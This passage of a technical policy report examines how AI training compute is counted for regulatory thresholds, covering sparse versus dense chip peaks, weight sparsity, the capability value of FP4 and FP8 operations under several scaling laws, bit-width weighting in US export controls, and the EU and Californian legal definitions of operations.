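Multiplying the hours of a dense run by a chip's sparse peak doubles the count. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100 hours, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the dense BF16 peak and 35% utilization. Using the printed sparse peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s raises the count to 7.7 × 10^25. Using the Commission's assumed 50% utilization as well raises it to 1.1 × 10^26, above the American threshold. For FP8 runs, the printed sparse peak is 3,958 teraFLOP/s. Applying it to DeepSeek-V3's hours at 50% utilization gives 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than five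 times DeepSeek's own count and twice the EU's threshold.

The mistake is hard to spot from the result. If an inspector compares Meta's declared figure with the hours at the sparse peak, the implied utilization is 17%, which is low but close to the 18% of the Beam run. The simplest way to avoid the mistake is to ask the developer for the dense peak in the training format.

### How newer chips state their peaks

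NVIDIA has changed its practice twice since the H100. On the page for its eight-chip HGX boards, NVIDIA gives both numbers for FP4 on its Blackwell chips and only the sparse one for FP8 and BF16. For Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, it gives dense numbers for everything except FP4 inference, which means running a finished model. Dividing the Blackwell boards by eight and halving where the footnotes say so gives the peaks per chip:

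| Peak per chip (thousand TFLOP/s), dense / sparse | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.25 / 4.5 | 2.25 / 4.5 | 4 / not given |
| FP8 | 4.5 / 9 | 4.5 / 9 | 17.5 / not given |
| FP4 | 9 / 18 | 13.5 / 18 | 35 / 50 |

Halving a chip's sparse speed does not always give its dense speed. For FP4 on the B300, halving gives 9, a third below the true 13.5, because NVIDIA raised the chip's dense FP4 speed but not its sparse speed. On Rubin, halving 50 gives 25, but the dense speed is 35.

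The change of convention also makes comparisons between generations misleading. NVIDIA lists a BF16 speed of 36 petaFLOP/s for a Blackwell board and 32 for a Rubin board, so Rubin appears slower. But the Blackwell figure assumes sparsity, and without it the figure is 18.

Advertised speeds for whole data centres combine the effects of sparsity and number format. On its page for the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin chips, NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips at 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for inference in sparse FP4. The same site peaks at 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s for FP4 training and 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s in BF16. Using the inference figure to estimate a BF16 training run would overstate the peak by a factor of 12.5.

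Even Rubin's dense FP4 peak can lead to overcounting, because it is almost nine times the BF16 peak, compared with four times on the B200. If only about half of the BF16 running time speeds up in FP4, as in NVIDIA's Blackwell tests, multiplying Rubin's FP4 peak by a utilization measured in BF16 would overcount compute nearly fivefold.

Cerebras, which makes chips the size of a silicon wafer, designs its cores to skip zeros in any pattern. A sparse peak for such a chip depends on the share of zeros the company assumes, so halving that peak would not give a reliable dense peak.

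### Counting a weight-sparse run

Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations on parameters that are both active and non-zero, which reduces N in the architecture-based count. For the hardware-based count, they recommend substituting the corresponding peak when a run uses structured sparsity.

The chip's dense peak is the one that matches a count of non-zero parameters, even for a sparse run. Take a model with 10 billion parameters, half of them zero, trained on 10 trillion tokens. Only 5 billion parameters count, so the total is 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Suppose for now that the chip can skip half of the work in every matrix multiplication and does the rest at its ordinary dense speed. Chip-hours multiplied by the dense peak then give 3 × 10^23 FLOP, while the sparse peak gives 6 × 10^23 because it includes the multiplications the chip skipped.

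Real training cannot skip that much. One of the three multiplications in each linear layer multiplies the layer's inputs by the gradients to calculate how each parameter should change. It does not use the parameters themselves, so their zeros save nothing. If structured sparsity halves the other two multiplications, the total falls from six operations per stored parameter to four, and training speeds up by at most 1.5 times. The second multiplication uses the parameter matrix with rows and columns swapped, so halving both requires the zeros to follow the pattern along both rows and columns. If they follow it only along the rows, the total is five operations and the speedup is at most 1.2 times.

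In the example, the chip would carry out 4 × 10^23 FLOP, a third more than the rule counts. Whether the extra operations should count depends on the training method. If the zeros stay in the same places during training, the program calculates changes for parameters that must stay zero and then discards them, much like recomputed activations. If the developer lets the zeros change places, the program may use those calculations to decide which parameters to make nonzero again. The calculations then help shape the model, so the Commission's general rule would include them.

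NVIDIA presented a sparsity feature for Rubin that skips values *near* zero, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Unlike skipping zeros, this changes the result slightly. A count based on non-zero parameters would therefore include operations that the chip skipped.

The feature is an option for inference software, so ordinary pre-training does not use it. It could still affect a declared figure, because the Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data. A developer that generated such data on Rubin with sparsity on would use fewer than the usual 2N operations per token, so a count based on the model's design would be somewhat too high.

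### Whether skipped operations matter to capability

Erben and colleagues write that both techniques reduce computation "while maintaining model capabilities", but they cite no test. Their statement compares a sparse model with a dense model of the same total size, and the dense model needs more compute. Judging whether FLOP remain a good proxy for capability requires comparing sparse and dense models trained with the same FLOP. If the sparse model does better, counting only active, non-zero parameters underestimates its capability.

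Evidence from NVIDIA suggests that mixture-of-experts models get more capability per operation than dense models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* reports better accuracy than NVIDIA's previous small model with less than half as many active parameters. This is weak evidence about sparsity, because NVIDIA also added more than 3 trillion new tokens of training data and changed other parts of the process. Developers' choices may be stronger evidence. DeepSeek and NVIDIA could have used the same number of operations to train smaller dense models and avoided routing tokens between chips, so they presumably expect more capability per operation from the sparse design.

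There is less evidence about the use of weight sparsity. Meta, DeepSeek and NVIDIA don't report using it in the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 or Nemotron 3 Nano. NVIDIA has a strong incentive to promote sparse training, yet it rates Rubin's training speed without sparsity. However, ServeTheHome reports that an NVIDIA slide mentioned structured sparsity for both training and inference, so this may change. Companies that keep their methods secret could already be using it, although the limit of 1.5 times would make the benefit modest.

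The active count could understate a sparse model's capability only by a limited amount. At most, a model with half its parameters at zero would be as good as a dense model of the same total size, which would make its compute worth twice its count. With the illustrative exponent of 0.05 used earlier, doubling compute removes about 3% of the loss above the minimum. For Nemotron 3 Nano, the limit is a factor of ten in compute, which removes about 11%. Reaching it would require the experts that don't process a token to be as valuable as the ones that do.

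Counting all parameters to allow for this would make the figure depend on a design choice that adds almost no arithmetic. If each mixture-of-experts layer in Nano had 256 experts instead of 128, and still used 6, the model would have about 61 billion parameters. The count over all parameters would rise from 4.7 × 10^24 to 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, while the chips did essentially the same work. The active count would stay at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. An estimate from chip-hours and the dense peak would also stay the same, provided the extra experts did not slow the chips down.

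## How much a low-precision operation adds to capability

A narrow number format makes each operation less exact, which may reduce how much it adds to the model's capability, but unlike sparsity it doesn't change how many operations a run performs. Researchers measure the effect by training the same model on the same tokens in two formats, so that any difference in loss, apart from random variation, comes from the format. They usually report the difference as a loss gap, the percentage by which the low-precision run's loss exceeds the other run's.

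### Runs that differ only in format

The longest comparison of this kind is in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*. NVIDIA trained its 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The gap in loss stayed below 1% for the first 80% of training, then widened to slightly more than 1.5% as NVIDIA lowered the learning rate. There was no BF16 run, so the gap shows only how much worse NVFP4 did than FP8.

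The gap is hard to see in benchmark scores, for which NVIDIA ran both models in BF16:

| Benchmark score (%) | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| Multilingual average | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Common-sense average | 77.29 | 76.75 |
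| Code average | 59.52 | 56.67 |

The FP4 model fell behind most clearly on code, by 2.85 points. NVIDIA suspects noise, because the score on one of the two code benchmarks dropped at the last saved copy of the model. This is plausible. Agrusa and colleagues trained two smaller models three times each with the same FP4 recipe, and the code average varied by 5.6% to 6.8% between runs, more than the 12-billion-parameter model's 4.8% deficit. But the noise also weakens the favourable results. MMLU-Pro scores varied by 6.3% for one of the smaller models and 9.8% for the other, so the near-perfect match between 62.58% and 62.62% is partly luck.

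Benchmarks would probably not reveal even a large difference in what each operation contributes. If an FP4 operation were worth only half as much as an FP8 one, the FP4 model would resemble an FP8 model trained with half the compute. That gap equals five or six months of growth in training compute at recent rates. Loss is a more sensitive measure, since training loss varied by only about 0.06% for one model and 0.03% for the other in the repeated runs.

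The comparison by Agrusa and colleagues does include BF16 runs. They trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters and the mixture-of-experts model Nemotron 3 Nano on one trillion tokens each. With their best recipe, which kept the last 15% of layers in BF16, the gap to BF16 was just under 1.2% for the dense model and just under 0.81% for Nano. With NVIDIA's 2025 recipe, the gaps were about 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points larger, respectively. The gaps and the improvement are both several times the variation between repeated runs, so they are real.

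The gaps apply only to that mixture of formats, because the dense model diverged when every layer was in FP4. Gaps from shorter runs are less reliable, because recipe rankings from short tests often reverse later.

A lower loss did not reliably raise benchmark scores. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the lower-loss recipe scored 27.6 on MMLU-Pro and the older one 29.7, a difference within the noise. Only two of the twelve score differences between the recipes exceeded the noise, and both favoured the lower-loss recipe.

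### Low precision as a smaller model

Comparing single runs doesn't show how the penalty changes with the size of the model or the number of tokens. For that, researchers add precision to a scaling law. They usually start from the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as in 6ND, and E is the floor on the loss, written L₀ in the simpler formula based on compute. A, B, α and β are positive constants fitted to training runs. The law has separate terms for the loss due to a model that is too small and the loss due to too little data, whereas the simpler formula combines them.

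Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, treat low precision as a reduction in the number of parameters. They replace N with an effective number:

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P_w/γ_w)) × (1 − e^(−P_a/γ_a)) × (1 − e^(−P_kv/γ_kv))

P_w is the number of bits for the parameters, P_a for the activations and P_kv for the values stored for attention. Each γ is a constant that sets how quickly the benefit of extra bits fades for that part. With many bits, every bracket is close to 1, so the effective number of parameters is close to the actual number. With few bits, the brackets shrink, and their product shrinks faster than any one of them.

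"Scaling Laws for Precision" fitted the formula to 465 training runs of models with 30 to 220 million parameters, trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. The runs rounded values to integers of 3 to 12 bits in the forward pass only, with BF16 runs for comparison.

The fitted constants, including small offsets that the formula above omits, give shares at 4 bits of 0.70 for the parameters, 0.33 for the activations and 0.83 for attention. The product of the three shares is 0.19 at 4 bits and 0.83 at 8 bits.

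A BF16 model with 19% of the 4-bit model's parameters, trained on the same tokens, would reach the same loss. By the 6ND formula, it would also need 19% of the operations, so one BF16 operation would contribute as much as about five 4-bit ones.

To find the best precision, Kumar and colleagues set the cost of a run to

C = (6/16) × N × D × P

which is the architecture-based count weighted by bit width, so a 4-bit operation costs a quarter of a 16-bit one. For a fixed cost, the lowest loss came at 7 to 8 bits, whatever the budget. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the operations a developer can afford, and each keeps 83% of its value, so the exchange pays. Going from 8 bits to 4 doubles them again, but each keeps less than a quarter of the value it had at 8 bits.

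If the developer instead fixes the model's size and chooses only the precision and the number of tokens, the best precision rises slowly with compute, because a small model with plenty of data gains more from extra effective parameters than from extra text. Kumar and colleagues also trained models with 220 million to 1.6 billion parameters in floating-point formats from FP4 to FP32, using equal compute. The best format was again close to 8 bits, but the predictions based on integer formats became less accurate at 4 bits.

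### Other estimates for four bits

The optimum moved when rounding methods improved. In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) spread out extreme values before rounding and chose the scale that minimized the average error. In the backward pass, they ignored the gradients of values that rounding had changed a lot. They trained models with 30 to 800 million parameters, mostly on 100 tokens per parameter. Their law also multiplies N by a factor that depends on precision: 0.16 at 2 bits, 0.43 at 3 bits, 0.70 at 4 bits and 1.02, effectively no loss, at 8 bits.

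With these shares, halving the width from 8 bits to 4 is worthwhile, since each operation keeps 69% of its value and the developer can perform twice as many. Panferov and colleagues therefore put the optimum at about 4 bits. But they derived it for the narrower case of a developer who has almost unlimited data and wants the best model for a given cost of running it. The backward pass, which contains two thirds of the training operations, stayed in 16 bits.

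Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, put all three multiplications of each linear layer in MXFP4, the older FP4 format. Their law has one share for parameters and another for data:

L = (A ÷ (N × eff_N)^α + B ÷ (D × eff_D)^β)^γ + E

Rounding in the forward pass makes the model behave like a smaller one, which lowers eff_N. Rounding in the backward pass makes the gradients less accurate, so the model needs more tokens to learn the same amount, which lowers eff_D. In fits to models with 30 million parameters, their method reached an eff_N of 0.64 and an eff_D of 0.94. A full-precision run with 64% of the parameters and 94% of the tokens would match the FP4 run, so each FP4 operation counts as 0.64 × 0.94 = 0.60 of a full-precision one.

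| Value of one operation (16-bit = 1) | 4 bits | 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight implied by bit width | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Panferov and colleagues | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| Castro and colleagues | 0.60 | 1 (assumed) |

The estimates all put the value of an 8-bit operation well above half that of a 16-bit operation, the ratio that bit width implies. For 4-bit operations, the estimates differ by a factor of almost four, and the quarter that bit width implies falls between them.

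Much of the disagreement seems to come from the activations. Kumar and colleagues used a single scale factor for each matrix of activations, so one extreme value could spoil the rounding of the others, whereas MXFP4 has a scale factor for every 32 values. They acknowledge that using a single scale factor may explain some of the sensitivity to low precision. But in a side test, reducing the precision of activations did more harm than reducing that of parameters, even when both had equally fine scales.

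The evidence is more consistent when only the parameters have low precision. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) fitted the same type of law to such models, which had 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters. Its constants give shares of about 0.67 to 0.72 at 4 bits, close to the 0.70 in the older law. It also found that, for a fixed amount of memory when running the model, a larger model with 1-bit parameters performs best. This doesn't change the training compute count, because the training arithmetic was in high precision. A "1-bit model" of this kind uses as much training compute as any BF16 model with the same number of parameters and tokens.

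All of these laws come from small models. Llama 3.1 405B has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit by Kumar and colleagues and about 500 times as many as the largest in *QuEST*. Castro and colleagues also trained a model with 7 billion parameters, but mainly to check that training stayed stable. Its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 17.77 in FP4 and 16.40 in BF16, so its loss was 2.9% higher in FP4. That gap is much larger than those in NVIDIA's tests.

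With its published constants, their law predicts a loss gap of 2.2% for Nemotron 3 Nano (using active parameters), 1.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.0% for the 12-billion-parameter model. The measured gaps were 0.81%, 1.2% and 1.5%. The law gets the order of magnitude right at hundreds of times the scale of the data it was fitted to, but it overstates the penalty, as one would expect given that NVIDIA's recipes keep about 15% of the layers in BF16 and use a format with finer scales.

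### From a loss gap to the value of an operation

For a run with a measured gap, the value of an FP4 operation is the number of operations a higher-precision run would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the FP4 run used. Calculating this ratio requires a scaling law, and the result depends heavily on which law is used.

The simplest assumption is that loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05) with no floor, so the exponent applies to the whole loss. A gap of g then makes an operation worth

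v = (1 + g)^(−1/0.05) = (1 + g)^(−20)

For Nemotron 3 Nano, 1.0081^(−20) is 0.85, so a BF16 run with 85% of the operations would end at the same loss. This result is sensitive to the assumed exponent of 0.05. An exponent of 0.1 would give 0.92.

A law with a floor gives lower values, because compute can reduce only the part of the loss above the floor. Take the Chinchilla law with the constants usually quoted for it: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.336, B = 410.7 and β = 0.283. These are also assumptions, since different data and model designs give different constants. For NVIDIA's model with 12 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the calculation goes as follows:

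- The parameter term is 0.167 and the data term 0.086, so the loss above the floor is 0.253 and the total loss 1.943.
- A gap of 1.5% adds 0.029 to the total.
- Relative to the part above the floor, that is an increase of 11.5%.
- Cutting the parameters and the tokens to 71% each, which halves the operations, raises the loss by the same amount.

A model with 8.5 billion parameters trained on 7.1 trillion tokens in FP8 would therefore match the FP4 model with about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 7.2 × 10^23, so each FP4 operation is worth about half an FP8 operation. This calculation assumes the developer shrinks the model and the dataset in equal proportion. A developer that kept all 12 billion parameters and cut only the tokens could match the FP4 loss with 36% of the operations, because this model already has a great deal of data for its size.

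The table shows the same calculation for the other runs, and for the law in *Quartet*, which has a floor of 1.35.

| Run | Loss gap | Value, no floor | Value, floor 1.69 | Value, floor 1.35 | Weight by bit width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano, 1 trillion tokens | 0.81% to BF16 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 1.2% to BF16 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
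| 12 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 1.5% to FP8 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

In the two comparisons with BF16, an FP4 operation is worth about three-quarters of a BF16 operation, or three times what its bit width implies. The baseline for the 12-billion-parameter run was FP8, and both bit width and the Chinchilla constants make an FP4 operation worth half of an FP8 one. The two values match by coincidence, for this particular gap and set of constants, but the match means that this run, unlike the other two, is not evidence against weighting by bit width. Relative to BF16, an FP4 operation in this run would be worth less than 0.50 if FP8 training loses anything, and about 0.50 if it doesn't.

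Each value is an average over a whole run, including the layers that stayed in BF16. If 15% of Nano's operations kept their full value, the FP4 operations alone would be worth about 0.74 instead of 0.78.

The result can depend heavily on the floor. Kumar and colleagues fitted a floor of 2.76, and their law puts the 12-billion-parameter model only 0.05 above it. A gap of 1.5% would then make an FP4 operation worth about 0.08. They warn that their constants are unlikely to be useful for other models and data, and this value is probably far too low. A regulator would have the same problem with any scaling law, because nobody can observe the floor directly and a developer's estimate of it depends on the developer's data.

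### Recipe, scale and use

Low-precision operations of the same width can differ greatly in value depending on the training method. In the *Quartet* experiments, Castro and colleagues trained 30-million-parameter models with several published methods for low-precision training. One method, designed for 8-bit integers and adapted to FP4, had a parameter share of 0.01 and a data share of 0.07, so its operations had almost no value. The best earlier method used 4-bit integers and had shares of 0.50 and 0.15, or 0.08 per operation. Two others were unstable. Their own method reached 0.60 per operation.

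Better recipes continue to raise the value. With the Chinchilla constants above, Agrusa and colleagues' improvement to NVIDIA's 2025 recipe raises it from about 0.70 to 0.78 for Nano and from 0.60 to 0.65 for the dense model, even though both recipes use NVFP4 on the same type of chip. Any weight that a regulator derived from the older results would already be too low.

A low-precision operation might be worth less in larger runs. If the gap stayed at 1.5% for a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the Chinchilla constants would make an FP4 operation worth 0.28, because the loss above the floor is about half as large for such a model and the same gap therefore represents more compute. The laws in *Scaling Laws for Precision* and *Quartet*, however, imply that the value doesn't change with scale, since each precision keeps a constant share of the parameters and data.

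*Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a simple model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Rounding reduced the model's effective amount of data in every case. Rounding errors of fixed size, as in integer formats, also reduced the model's effective size, but errors proportional to the value, as in floating-point formats, did not. Both types added error that a larger model or more data would not remove.

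If language models behave the same way, the gap will make up a growing share of the loss above the floor as runs get larger, and the value of a low-precision operation will fall. NVFP4 probably lies between the two cases, because the smallest FP4 values are evenly spaced, like integers, and the larger ones are further apart. The measured gaps increase with the size of the run, from 0.81% at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to 1.2% at 5 × 10^22 and 1.5% at 7 × 10^23. But the three runs differ in data, recipe and baseline, so the trend is only weak evidence. Two runs with the same recipe, at 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, would be much better evidence.

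The value of a low-precision operation also depends on how the developer uses the finished model. Many developers round a model's parameters to 4 bits after training to make it cheaper to run. Kumar and colleagues found that rounding does more damage to models trained on more tokens per parameter, and that beyond some point further training makes the rounded model worse. A model trained in low precision loses less. For the 7-billion-parameter model in *Quartet*, perplexity was 16.40 in BF16, 18.19 when Castro and colleagues rounded the BF16 model to 4 bits, and 17.77 when they trained it in FP4. The FP4 operations therefore added slightly more capability than the BF16 ones for a model that will run in 4 bits.

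Chip speeds give a rough lower limit on how much developers expect a low-precision operation to be worth. At NVIDIA's measured speeds, a chip does about 1.59 times as many operations per hour in FP4 as in BF16, so FP4 produces a better model for the same chip-hours only if each operation is worth more than 0.63 of a BF16 one. The two runs by Agrusa and colleagues exceed this threshold under all three laws in the table, though the dense model does so only narrowly when the law has a floor. FP4 is only about 1.2 times as fast as FP8, so an FP4 operation must be worth more than 0.84 of an FP8 one. NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run falls below that threshold under all three laws. NVIDIA has since adopted NVFP4 for much larger models, so it presumably expects smaller gaps, faster chips or memory savings to make up the difference.

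The value of an FP4 operation relative to a BF16 one varies with the training recipe and possibly with the size of the run. It is about 0.65 to 0.85 with the best current recipes for medium-sized models, but it can be close to zero with a careless recipe. For a run ten or a hundred times larger, it could be anywhere in between. A weight of one quarter is too low for the recipes that developers are likely to use today, and a higher weight chosen from the same experiments would go out of date when recipes next improve.

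## Whether to weight operations by precision

If an FP4 operation is worth roughly 0.65 to 0.85 of a BF16 one, counting them equally gives the FP4 operation somewhat too much weight, and weighting by bit width gives it far too little. Guidance on AI models has so far used equal counting.

### Reasons for counting equally

The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* gives the usual argument against weighting operations by precision, which is that the "primary driver of capabilities is the total number of operations." The Forum would therefore count every numerical operation the same, though it acknowledges that the workload behind an operation may differ with precision. It cites no experiment to support the argument.

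The European Commission takes the same position in paragraph 125 of its guidelines, for both the architecture-based and the hardware-based count, and gives no reason. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and under their timetable it can impose fines from August 2026.

Erben and colleagues write that developers choose FP16 over FP32 because it is faster and a model trained in FP32 with the same number of operations performs only marginally better. They recommend counting all formats equally, and give FP32, FP16 and FP8 as examples but don't mention FP4. Scaling-law estimates put one 8-bit operation as equivalent to between 0.83 and 1.02 16-bit operations, which supports equal counting down to FP8. For FP4, equal counting overstates a run's compute by a factor of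 about 1.2 to 1.5.

This overcount is limited if developers use FP4 only when it speeds up training. At NVIDIA's measured speeds, that requires each FP4 operation to be worth more than 0.63 of a BF16 operation, so counting them equally overstates compute by a factor of less than 1.59. The limit may not hold if a developer chooses FP4 for other reasons, such as saving memory.

### How export controls weight by bits

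Bit-width weighting already has legal force in US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that administers them, rates AI chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed (trillions of operations per second) × bit length of the operation

*BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre services company Introl, lists NVIDIA's H200 at 989.5 trillion FP16 operations per second and a TPP of 15,832, which is 989.5 × 16. It lists AMD's MI325X at 1,300 trillion and a TPP of 20,800. Both chips are below the TPP limit of 21,000 that BIS (2026) set for case-by-case review of chip exports to China and Macau. BIS also set a limit on memory bandwidth, and licence applications for chips above either limit still face a presumption of denial.

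TPP is a rating for chips. Exporters calculate the total for a shipment by adding up the TPP of each integrated circuit, according to the copy of the licensing rules on CustomsMobile. The calculation doesn't include the model, dataset or training time.

Weighting by bit length makes sense for export controls. An exporter can't know which format the buyer will use, so a rating that doesn't depend on the format is useful. If the H200 runs twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16, as the H100 does, its total processing performance (TPP) is 15,832 in either format. For a training run, however, the developer knows the format, and the regulator wants to know what the operations contributed to the model.

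Even for chips, the weighting works less well than it used to. Weighted by bit length, the dense speeds on NVIDIA's product pages give a B300 a rating of 36,000 in BF16 or FP8 but 54,000 in FP4, and a Rubin chip 64,000 in BF16 but 140,000 in FP8 or FP4. The bit length no longer cancels the difference in speed between formats, because NVIDIA has added more circuits for the narrow formats than their bit widths would imply.

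An earlier American measure also took narrow operations into account. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006) records why the government dropped it. Officials from several departments concluded that it had not kept up with computer architecture and no longer met national security objectives. Their main complaint was that it rated cheap, widely available machines as highly as specialized supercomputers, so the episode is only indirect evidence against weighting by width.

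### The energy adjustment for 1-bit models

Erben and colleagues recommend counting operations equally at every precision, but they suggest a different formula for BitNet, a design by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) in which each parameter takes only one bit. Multiplying by such a parameter just keeps or flips the sign of the other number, so the chip has to do little more than add.

Their calculation uses energy figures from the BitNet paper for a model with 30 billion parameters:

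- FP16 arithmetic: 5.21 for multiplications + 2.45 for additions = 7.66
- BitNet arithmetic: 0.06 for multiplications + 0.14 for additions = 0.20
- Ratio: 7.66 ÷ 0.20 = 38.3
- New coefficient: 6 ÷ 38.3 ≈ 0.16

The formula 6ND then becomes 0.16ND. The count for a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would fall from 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to 4.8 × 10^22, below even the Commission's threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models.

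Erben and colleagues give their energy figures in picojoules, which is probably a mistake. *Memory and Evaluation Metrics*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Emer and Sze, 2026), lists 2014 values of 1.1 picojoules for an FP16 multiplication and 0.4 for an addition. A multiply-add on a newer chip should need less than their total of 1.5 picojoules, but the figure Erben and colleagues report is five times as much. Their figures are more likely totals for a larger piece of work, which would leave the ratio unchanged.

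A more serious problem is that 0.16ND mixes training with inference. Erben and colleagues describe it as BitNet's *inference* compute, but the six in 6ND includes the backward pass, and inference takes only two operations per parameter. If 1-bit parameters produce savings only in the forward pass, dividing its two operations by 38.3 gives 0.05, and adding the backward pass's four gives a total of about 4.05ND. The ratio is also uncertain, because Erben and colleagues cite savings between 8.8 and 38.8 times. The lower figure would give 0.68ND, more than four times their result.

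They also advise developers of such models to calculate "actual operations performed rather than theoretical full-precision equivalents". Using an energy ratio goes against this advice because it converts low-energy operations into a smaller number of high-energy ones. Counting actual operations gives a much higher figure. Even if sign changes don't count, each parameter requires one addition in the forward pass and one in the step that passes the error backward. The third multiplication doesn't use the parameters and still takes two operations per parameter, which brings the total to 4ND.

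A 1-bit model trained with BF16 arithmetic takes the full 6ND operations, because the chip carries out every multiplication. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting such work, including multiplications by zero that the hardware carries out even when they are theoretically unnecessary.

Energy also makes a poor general weight for precision. Emer and Sze's figures allow a comparison with the weights implied by bit width and by measured capability:

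| One multiplication and one addition | FP32 | FP16 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (picojoules) | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.23 |
| Weight by energy (FP16 = 1) | 3.1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Weight by bit width | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight by effect on the model | slightly above 1 | 1 | 0.83 |

INT8 (the 8-bit integer format) has a measured weight of 0.83, from the scaling law by Kumar and colleagues, and an energy weight less than a fifth as large. Most of a chip's energy doesn't go to arithmetic. Reading 32 bits from main memory takes 640 picojoules according to the same slides, about 140 times as much as an FP32 multiplication and addition.

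### The same run under each rule

Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold of 10^25 for systemic risk. The developer can train the same model on the same tokens in BF16, entirely in FP8, or in FP4 with 15% of the operations left in BF16.

| Count (10^25 FLOP) | BF16 | FP8 | 85% FP4, 15% BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Weighted by bit width | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
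| Weighted by measured value | 1.6 | 1.3–1.6 | 1.0–1.4 |

Changing the format raises the finished model's loss by only about 1%, but under bit-width weighting it takes the run from above the threshold to well below it. The developer could train with up to 2.8 × 10^25 FP4 and BF16 operations before crossing the threshold. It would give up nothing by switching, since FP4 also needs fewer chip-hours. Such a rule would exempt the developers who adopt new formats earliest, and they tend to have the largest runs.

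Equal counting creates a weaker, opposite incentive to train in higher precision. Suppose a developer could reach its target loss with 0.9 × 10^25 operations in BF16 but would need between 1.06 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25 in FP4, which would cross the threshold. Staying in BF16 would keep it under the threshold but take 3% to 35% more chip-hours at NVIDIA's measured speeds. Some developers near the threshold might accept the extra chip-hours. The regulator would lose little, because a BF16 model just under the threshold is about as capable as the FP4 model that would have crossed it.

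Casper and colleagues argue that developers will find creative ways to game a narrow count if they gain from making a model's training compute look small. They direct this warning at the Frontier Model Forum, whose exclusions for recomputation and discarded branches they consider loopholes. The warning also applies to precision, which they do not discuss. A discount for low-precision operations would be easier to exploit than either exclusion, since developers already want to switch to narrower formats.

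Weighting by measured value avoids most of the distortion in the table, but someone has to choose the weight and revise it whenever training recipes improve. A developer would also have an incentive to submit the experiments that gave its operations the lowest value.

### Mixed precision

Counting every operation equally works for mixed-precision training without a record of which layers ran in which format. Any count weighted by precision requires that record, which the activity counters on NVIDIA's chips can't supply.

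Bit-width weighting also requires several conventions. A 1-bit parameter multiplied by a BF16 activation could count as a 1-bit operation or a 16-bit one, a sixteenfold difference. Using the wider of the two inputs would remove most of that difference. Additions also need a convention, because the chip multiplies FP4 values but adds the products in a wider format. If the sums are always in FP32, a multiplication and an addition together handle 4 + 32 = 36 bits in FP4 and 16 + 32 = 48 in BF16. The weight for FP4 relative to BF16 would then be 0.75 instead of 0.25, which falls inside the measured range only by coincidence.

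The counting method would also affect how developers train. Under bit-width weighting, switching from FP4 to BF16 for the last 20% of the tokens, as in NVIDIA's test, would raise the declared count by about 35%. A developer near a threshold might skip the switch and accept a slightly worse model. Under equal counting, the switch would not change the total.

Despite these problems, weighting could still make sense if a law aims to track the resources a developer spends, so that small companies escape its burdens, because FP4 operations cost less. But bit width is a poor measure of that saving. In NVIDIA's test, FP4 operations took about 0.63 as much chip time as BF16 ones, not the 0.25 that bit width implies. Casper and colleagues propose a cleaner solution, which is to set separate thresholds for cost and compute. A developer that saves money through FP4 would then report a lower cost and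 the same number of operations.

### Integer and ternary arithmetic in the law

The EU threshold is measured in floating-point operations. The AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) defines one as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", and describes these numbers as typically an integer of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent of a fixed base. California's SB 53 instead refers to "integer or floating-point operations", the same wording as the 2023 executive order.

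The difference could matter for a developer that trains in INT8. INT8 values are integers that share scale factors, much as the values in an NVFP4 block do. If the scale factors are powers of two, each value is an integer scaled by an exponent of a fixed base, which fits the EU's description of a floating-point number even though the chip uses its integer circuits. With other scale factors, the rescaling involves floating-point numbers, but the multiplications and additions that make up most of the computation do not.

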